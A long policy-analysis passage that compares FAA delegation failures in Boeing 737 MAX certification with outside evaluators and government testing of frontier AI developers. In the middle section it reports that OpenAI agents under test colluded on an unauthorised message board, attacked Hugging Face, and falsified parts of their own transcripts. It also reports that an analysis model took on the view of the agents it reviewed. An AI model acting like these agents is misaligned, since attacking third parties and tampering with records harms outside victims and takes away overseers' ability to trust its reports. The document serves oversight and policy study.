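|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Colleagues wanted to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | Adopted the plan, with the representative's agreement |
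| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | Kept the single sensor |
| 2015–2018 | A Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" | Kept its assumptions about pilots' reactions |
| 2016 | Pilots might struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly | Made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Continued deliveries |

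The House committee found no evidence that the representatives had told the FAA about any of this. The simulator result was especially important because federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Failing to report did not always break a rule, however, because the FAA did not require representatives to pass on their concerns.

The FAA also failed to share information among its own offices. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The office that oversaw Boeing did not know either, because Boeing had not updated its certification plans. FAA test pilots knew but did not tell the other offices. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the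 manual.

Boeing replied that it had not hidden MCAS and had repeatedly named the system to regulators and described it as new. But the international panel concluded that Boeing's certification documents would not have shown FAA engineers key details, such as which signals the software used and how far it could move the tail. A 2021 audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

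Delegating only low-risk work has a flaw when the regulator relies on the company's own description to decide what is low-risk. Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modest change that would rarely activate, so the FAA, relying on that description, gave it little attention. To decide well what to check, the agency needed people who could recognise a dangerous change even when Boeing called it routine.

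### Pressure on the representatives, and on the FAA

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX programme said they knew of the survey but did not regard pressure as a significant problem. The survey does not prove that anyone approved an unsafe part, but the FAA later made similar allegations of pressure. According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing paid $1.21 million to settle two cases, both of which included claims that it had pressured representatives or interfered with their work.

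FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own experts. While the agency was certifying Boeing's 787, one of its engineers proposed enclosing the plane's lithium batteries in a steel container. A former FAA engineer testified that managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegated unit, which decided against an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two of the planes caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the model and then required a vented steel container.

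When the FAA later surveyed its safety staff, one employee said meetings with Boeing felt like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But Senate Commerce Committee investigators found that, even under intense public scrutiny, Boeing still inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA used these tests in deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

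### The defence of delegation

A company's engineers usually know its product better than any official can, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If the FAA took all this work back, it would have to hire many of the same engineers from the companies or leave new designs waiting for years.

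Defenders can also point to a strong safety record. In August 2018 the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, one passenger died in an accident on an American airline. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reported that the inspector general praised the agency's record even in a critical audit that year.

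This record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in itself, but it is weaker evidence for the system Boeing used. These figures exclude the MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also save lives, and many of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before the FAA let companies appoint their own representatives.

### The reform law of 2020

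Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but gave the FAA more control. The agency must now approve each new representative at an aircraft manufacturer and assign its own specialists to advise representatives and monitor their work. It may not delegate findings on a critical system until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA can impose larger fines on companies that put undue pressure on representatives. In 2024 Congress also set a deadline for representatives to complete ethics training, according to the notes to the law on CustomsMobile.

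These measures address specific failures with MCAS. A representative who doubts a design should now have someone at the FAA to call, and the agency should test an assumption such as the four-second reaction time before it delegates the work. But under the statute, reproduced in Civic Source's *49 U.S.C. § 44736*, representatives still work "under the supervision of" the company.

The law also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA appointed the panel in January 2023, two years after the law passed, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and made 53 recommendations in a report that the FAA published in February 2024. Although the law had given delegated staff better channels for raising safety concerns, some still questioned whether Boeing's reporting system would protect them from retaliation.

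### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. Accident investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, then put it back without its four bolts. Nobody had recorded the removal, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts.

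Delegation explains this failure less well than it explains MCAS. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each MAX, so the FAA itself had cleared this plane. By the time it did, the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been. An official who checks a finished product can miss a fault that would have been obvious in the factory a few weeks earlier.

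The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, and inspectors recorded 97 alleged breaches, according to an FAA presentation that the New York Times reported in March 2024. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage, failed seven of its 13 audits. Inspectors there saw mechanics checking a door seal with a hotel key card. The counts do not measure how dangerous each fault was, but they suggest that earlier oversight had missed a great deal.

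Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off and relied too much on auditing paperwork. The inspector general had made a similar criticism in 2015, finding that the FAA's oversight of delegated companies often caught minor matters such as paperwork errors and missed larger risks. The agency now put more inspectors in the Boeing and Spirit factories. It also limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, which gave Boeing a strong commercial reason to satisfy the inspectors.

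### Powers returned since 2025

The FAA began to relax these controls in 2025. It renewed Boeing's authority to do delegated work for three years from 1 June, as AVweb's *FAA Extends Boeing’s Delegated Inspection Program Amid Safety Improvements* reported. The agency said it had seen improvements "in most areas", according to Aviación al Día (2025). In September it let Boeing resume issuing final certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. In October it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

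The FAA said that sharing the work of issuing certificates with Boeing would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. After the door plug blowout, that is a sensible use of their time, as long as they actually move to the factory floor. Because the FAA and Boeing issue certificates in alternating weeks, the FAA could also usefully compare the faults later found in planes it cleared with those found in planes Boeing cleared. The alternation between federal and state bank examiners allowed a similar test.

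### What an AI agency would have to keep for itself

An agency overseeing frontier developers would be short of experts from the start, as the FAA has been, because most new AI PhDs already go into industry. It would be tempted to rely on the developers' own safety staff, on evaluators paid by the developers, or on licensed private verifiers. Some delegation may be unavoidable, but the Boeing case suggests that the agency should at least approve the people who act for it, require them to report serious doubts, and talk to them without going through their managers.

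The agency would also need enough specialists of its own to decide which work is too risky to delegate. A developer could describe a new ability for its AI agents as a small update, much as Boeing described MCAS as part of an older system. An official who had never worked closely with such agents would have little basis for disagreeing. Sending more inspectors after an accident can help the agency see more, as it did in Boeing's factories, but the agency cannot train experienced specialists in a few weeks.

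## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies began to admit outside evaluators in 2026. Unlike the representatives whom Boeing paid to check its aircraft for the government, these evaluators work for a different employer. That removes one conflict of interest, but they are still there because the company invited them. These private, voluntary arrangements are the closest frontier developers have come to accepting resident inspection.

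METR spent three weeks at Anthropic in March carrying out a planned test of one monitoring system. That summer, METR took on a harder job at OpenAI, investigating a serious incident while the company was still working out what had happened.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was on contract to METR. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. OpenAI released its own findings the same day, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the company had still not disclosed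 everything.

The investigators expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because they pointed out gaps in their data and OpenAI invited them back. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents did, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used an unauthorised message board. The investigators learned only on that visit that a term they had taken for the phase of a project was the name of an agent.

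The evaluators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To check one set of records against the other, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. A government inspector who depends on a company for records could use the same method to check whether the company has left something out.

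About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents had also worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts. The investigators found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All of these were small tests that were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Like a bank examiner, an inspector at an AI developer may have to worry that managers have altered the records, and also that models have done so without the managers knowing.

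### What the investigators could not check

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigators could not run it, so they could not test how it would behave in a similar situation. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Giving the investigators the same access as an employee would therefore not have helped. An AI law modelled on the nuclear access rule would need to cover material that a company has locked away from most of its own staff.

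Nor could the investigators search OpenAI's systems for themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI supplied it on several occasions. The company had also agreed with them in advance on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
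- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how training produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. In a public presentation, the company had said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither.

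These limits were reasonable for a quick inquiry into one event, but they excluded much of a resident inspector's normal work. Resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, for example, check whether a promised repair has fixed the problem. METR could describe what the agents did, but it could not tell the public whether OpenAI had made the same behavior less likely to happen again.

According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would let outside researchers run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also train a model without parts of that data to see whether it behaved differently. At OpenAI, the investigators were able to interview staff and read most of the transcripts. METR still sees a use for narrower investigations, which can give the public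 basic facts sooner.

### Help from a model that took part

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). A person reading at an ordinary pace would need more than a working week to read a million tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

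The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators caught several errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

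METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. It also acknowledged that it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. An inspectorate with as many records to review could reduce the problem by using another developer's model, although all large models may share some of these weaknesses.

### Payment and publication

METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of them on the analysis. Because the credits were used for this investigation, they were a much weaker inducement than cash would have been. However, METR could not have done the same analysis without them.

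OpenAI had more influence over publication. METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas a private version had more than 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The two organisations tried to agree on wording to show readers where something was missing. The first page states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions.

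OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. METR stood by its conclusions, but said in a footnote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls during drafting and editing.

This is unusually candid, and it closely resembles the New York Fed examiner's fear that pressing Goldman Sachs too hard would make the firm less open. But the examiner could return to Goldman whether or not the firm liked his questions, while METR would need another invitation. METR may have resisted the pressure well, but an evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation would find that harder.

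### The September pledges

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process and finished models. He named METR as a possible evaluator and pointed to the precedent of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic committed to the plan immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors.

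Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow AI development, and linked to METR's investigation. He argued that all frontier developers should act as if the incident had happened to them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed embedded evaluators, but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the responsibility on the companies. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, he said that a company should not release a product if it lacks confidence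 in the product's safety. This rule would not cover harm during internal testing.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

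Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord's recommendations were similar to his own proposal. The similarity may be limited, because a yearly audit could satisfy the accord's general aim, while an embedded evaluator is supposed to be present when employees decide to change a procedure or make an exception to it.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would provide embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Its staff are to test models and their safeguards, try to make the models misbehave, and assess whether the models act as Anthropic intends. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators would be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing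 them, and speak directly to employees.

That is much broader access than METR had at OpenAI. An evaluator who follows a model through training can ask about a problem before the company has settled on an explanation. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and no agreed way to pay them.

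For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. That forecast does not show how much Anthropic will pay for the work on its own premises, but it does suggest that both companies expect embedded evaluation to become a substantial business. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can offer the service to other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

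Accenture also has a reason outside its evaluation work to keep Anthropic happy. It was already Anthropic's commercial partner, and it helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presented this experience as an advantage, because Accenture knows how organisations use AI in practice. That knowledge could help an evaluator recognise which faults would matter to customers. However, a consulting firm that earns money from the spread of AI could lose business if it published a damaging report about a major supplier.

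Anthropic said that funding for outside evaluation should eventually come from governments or a pool. Until then, it intends to try several arrangements. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that the company was discussing pilots with METR and other organisations, which would use their own funding. If the pilots and Accenture's work examine similar questions, comparing their findings might show whether the source of funding affects the results.

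In a November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he included them among his principles for AI legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted without arguing that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Embedded evaluators could at least help establish whether people at Anthropic were doing their jobs.

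### The open letter on independence

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Under their minimum conditions, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator. The evaluator should also have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on what it finds.

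Accenture satisfies the condition on ownership, but its commercial partnership with Anthropic makes the condition on other business hard to meet. Whether it satisfies the condition on payment depends on the contract. The letter's minimum allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment is not tied to the findings. But even a fixed fee can depend on the findings in practice if the developer decides each year whether to renew the contract.

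In its announcement of the same day, Anthropic partly accepts the signatories' position. It concedes that direct funding should not be permanent, and its planned pilots would let some evaluators cover their own costs. On accountability, it says that embedded evaluators make the company's responsibility for safety easier to verify and do not reduce it. None of these points addresses an evaluator's other commercial interests. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI promised to embed external assessors and work closely with independent safety organisations, but did not say what would make an assessor independent.

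METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so it appears to meet the letter's conditions much better than Accenture does. But David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The field is small, and many of the people able to evaluate frontier models have worked with, studied with or taken grants from people in the developers' circle. Such ties do not show that METR has favoured anyone, but a rival of Anthropic could reasonably want a say in who inspects it. Public rules on conflicts of interest would make that easier to arrange than a private invitation does.

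### OpenAI dismisses METR's contact

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at the company.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

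Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

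OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's 9 October statement, which says a thorough investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It also told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the mishandling was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group.

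Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and the former employees have an obvious interest in having their version believed. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to give information to outsiders could easily break a confidentiality rule, especially if nobody has written down what the outsiders may know. That would let a company treat ordinary cooperation as misconduct, or an employee defend a real leak as part of the job.

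In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. They warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. METR declined to comment.

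Even a suspicion that OpenAI punished Korbak for talking to METR could make employees more careful about what they tell the next evaluator. The NRC can investigate whether employees at a nuclear plant are afraid to raise concerns, as it did at Holtec. But METR's agreement with OpenAI gave METR no authority to ask why its contact had lost his job.

### How the terms compare with a government resident's

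The table compares the two private arrangements with the position of a resident inspector at a US nuclear plant.

| | Nuclear resident | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The NRC | METR, with OpenAI's agreement | Anthropic chose Accenture |
| Who pays? | The NRC | METR, with free model credits from OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who can remove the inspector? | The NRC | OpenAI, by withdrawing its invitation | Presumably Anthropic, by ending the contract |
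| What may be published? | Inspection reports, with limits on sensitive material | Scope and terms, plus whatever OpenAI did not redact | No agreed standard, though Amodei has promised that evaluators may publish key findings |
| What follows from a bad finding? | A duty to correct it, and possibly extra inspection, a fine or a shutdown | Publicity | Publicity, and any change Anthropic chooses to make |

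The most serious weakness is probably that the company controls who is appointed as an evaluator and who is removed. Anthropic and OpenAI have not obviously looked for easy evaluators, and METR's report embarrassed OpenAI. But a company's attitude can change under commercial pressure, and it could replace a difficult evaluator by letting an agreement expire. The government requirement that Amodei wants would not necessarily solve this, because a law could require a developer to have an embedded evaluator and still let it choose a lenient one.

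The source of the money matters less if the developer cannot withhold it. Banks pay fees that support their supervisors, but a bank cannot stop paying an examiner who gives it a poor rating. A pooled fund could work similarly if developers had to contribute and someone else assigned the evaluators.

The private arrangement has done better than bank supervision at making findings public. METR's report appeared about six weeks after the attack ended, with excerpts from the agents' reasoning and a long account of what the investigators could not establish. The findings on Silicon Valley Bank became public only after the bank had failed. However, METR's disclosure depended largely on OpenAI's willingness to publish bad news about an incident that Hugging Face and others already knew about. Allowing the same detail about a fault that nobody outside the company had noticed would be a harder test.

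Publicity can change what developers do. The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Amodei to invite evaluators in, and Altman soon promised to do the same. But neither METR nor Accenture can order a developer to repair a safeguard, stop training a model or delay its release. If an evaluator thinks a model is too dangerous to release, Anthropic will still make the decision. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while it works with its evaluators.

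## What access governments have now, and what pending laws would add

Governments also test frontier models, but American and British officials need the developers' consent, much as METR does. The European Commission can compel a developer to cooperate, and three American states require developers to report on their safety work. Members of Congress have proposed stronger federal powers, but none of their bills had become law by the start of December 2026.

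### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models for the US government before release, mainly for national-security risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot require a developer to hand over a model.

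On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a framework for this kind of access, under which a developer could let the government examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Representative Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the order a step in the right direction but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He later introduced a bill to make such reviews compulsory. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would keep the agreements voluntary but set out in law the process for making them.

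The order gives officials no power to stop a release if a test goes badly, but they have found other ways to do so. The Commerce Department's export-control order made Anthropic withdraw two models in June because the department worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Around the same time, KQ2 reports, OpenAI faced a White House request to limit its most powerful model to partners that the government had approved. American officials could therefore stop a model from reaching customers, but they had no right to the routine information they would need to decide when to do so.

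### Who the centre answers to

The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that an official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. Some officials believed Burns was replaced because of the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has since served as acting director.

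In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that White House officials had also made the centre take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and the administration was working closely together.

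In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cited two former officials who said the White House had become directly involved in supervising the centre. The two, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent director and was not publishing its research.

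The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. Its statement said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership. In October, the news site The Information had reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An unnamed White House official said at the time that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its AI decisions. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed the report, the three would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

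This could make the centre more useful, since the people deciding whether to restrict a model would learn its test results sooner. Some observers also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. But the White House also promotes the American AI industry and has quarrelled with at least one of the companies in it. Testers who report to it could be pressured to play down a fault in one company's model or exaggerate a fault in another's. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders can't check because the assessments are unpublished.

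The centre has weaker protection from such pressure than the NRC. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms and their inspectors' reports are public, though the White House has still gained influence over the agency. The centre is not clearly independent of the companies either. Hatheway pointed out that it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. An inspectorate would need protection from both the White House and the companies, and Congress would probably have to provide it, because a president can reorganise a unit that no statute protects.

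### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, also tests models before release by agreement with the developers, and publishes some of its results. No law requires companies to give it access, and it cannot block a model's release. Its main advantage over the American centre is its larger budget. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

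The European Commission has legal powers that neither the American centre nor the British institute has. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including to its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

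After a bad result, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of $600 million.

These powers suit an investigation better than daily supervision. The Commission acts when it has a question, and the Act does not station officials at developers. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. If a developer in California used a model only to build its next one, the Commission might have difficulty applying the Act to that model.

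### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically about frontier developers. These laws rely mainly on what companies report about themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats them as an emerging consensus that Congress should turn into a national framework.

California's law has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which is a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These reports give the state some information about unreleased models, but the companies write the reports themselves. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

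New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. The department has experience supervising companies continuously, but the law does not provide for resident examiners at AI developers. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to have an outside auditor check them every year from 2028.

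| Arrangement | Who may test or enter | What they may demand | How often | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | Government testers, with consent | Nothing, though developers may offer up to 30 days' access | Usually before a release | No power of its own, though other officials have restricted models |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers, with consent | Nothing | Usually before a release | Advice to the developer and sometimes publication |
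| European Commission | Officials or experts they appoint | Documents, information and access to the model | When a question arises | Required changes, withdrawal from the market or a fine |
| State laws | In Illinois, outside auditors from 2028 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | After incidents, with quarterly summaries in California and yearly audits in Illinois | Mainly fines |

### The FRONTIER Act

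The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced it on 23 July. It would leave most inspection to private bodies and put an Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of them.

The obligations grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it did. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the framework was good enough as well as whether the company had followed it.

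Verifiers could request unredacted records and access to systems and staff. They would have to report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. If a verifier delivered a critical report, the Under Secretary and the developer would receive it at the same time. The developer would then have two weeks to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would have another week to say whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to report to the Under Secretary and publish the assessment, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

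This is much faster than bank supervision was at Silicon Valley Bank. But the bill is less clear about what happens if the developer disagrees. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying access, missing a report or misleading the government, and lists none for rejecting a recommended repair. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules might settle the question. Even then, a company that only just reached the "very large" threshold would take in about $4.6 million a day, so it could afford the maximum fine for some time.

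If a catastrophic risk is imminent, the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a much stronger power, to suspend a model for up to 45 days under a provisional order and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if deliberate, lead to ten years in prison. The power explicitly covers development and internal use, so a court could not limit it to models that customers already have.

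The bill would also prevent the president from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would make decisions more predictable than they were in 2026. It would separate verifiers from the AI industry, but the officials above them would not be politically independent. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and both would work for the administration.

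Fathom (2026), a non-profit organisation that developed the verification model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to press companies to fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of this power is probably the bill's most important weakness. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants mostly record faults that are far from being emergencies, in order to prevent them from becoming emergencies.

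### Bills for government testing

Other bills would have government employees examine models directly. Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before releasing or substantially modifying them. Developers would also have to provide information on training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the models have dangerous cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

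The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk also reports Gottheimer's argument that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a point about weapons, since the details a tester would need to check are often classified. That is not true of many questions about how a company runs its monitoring or handles its alerts.

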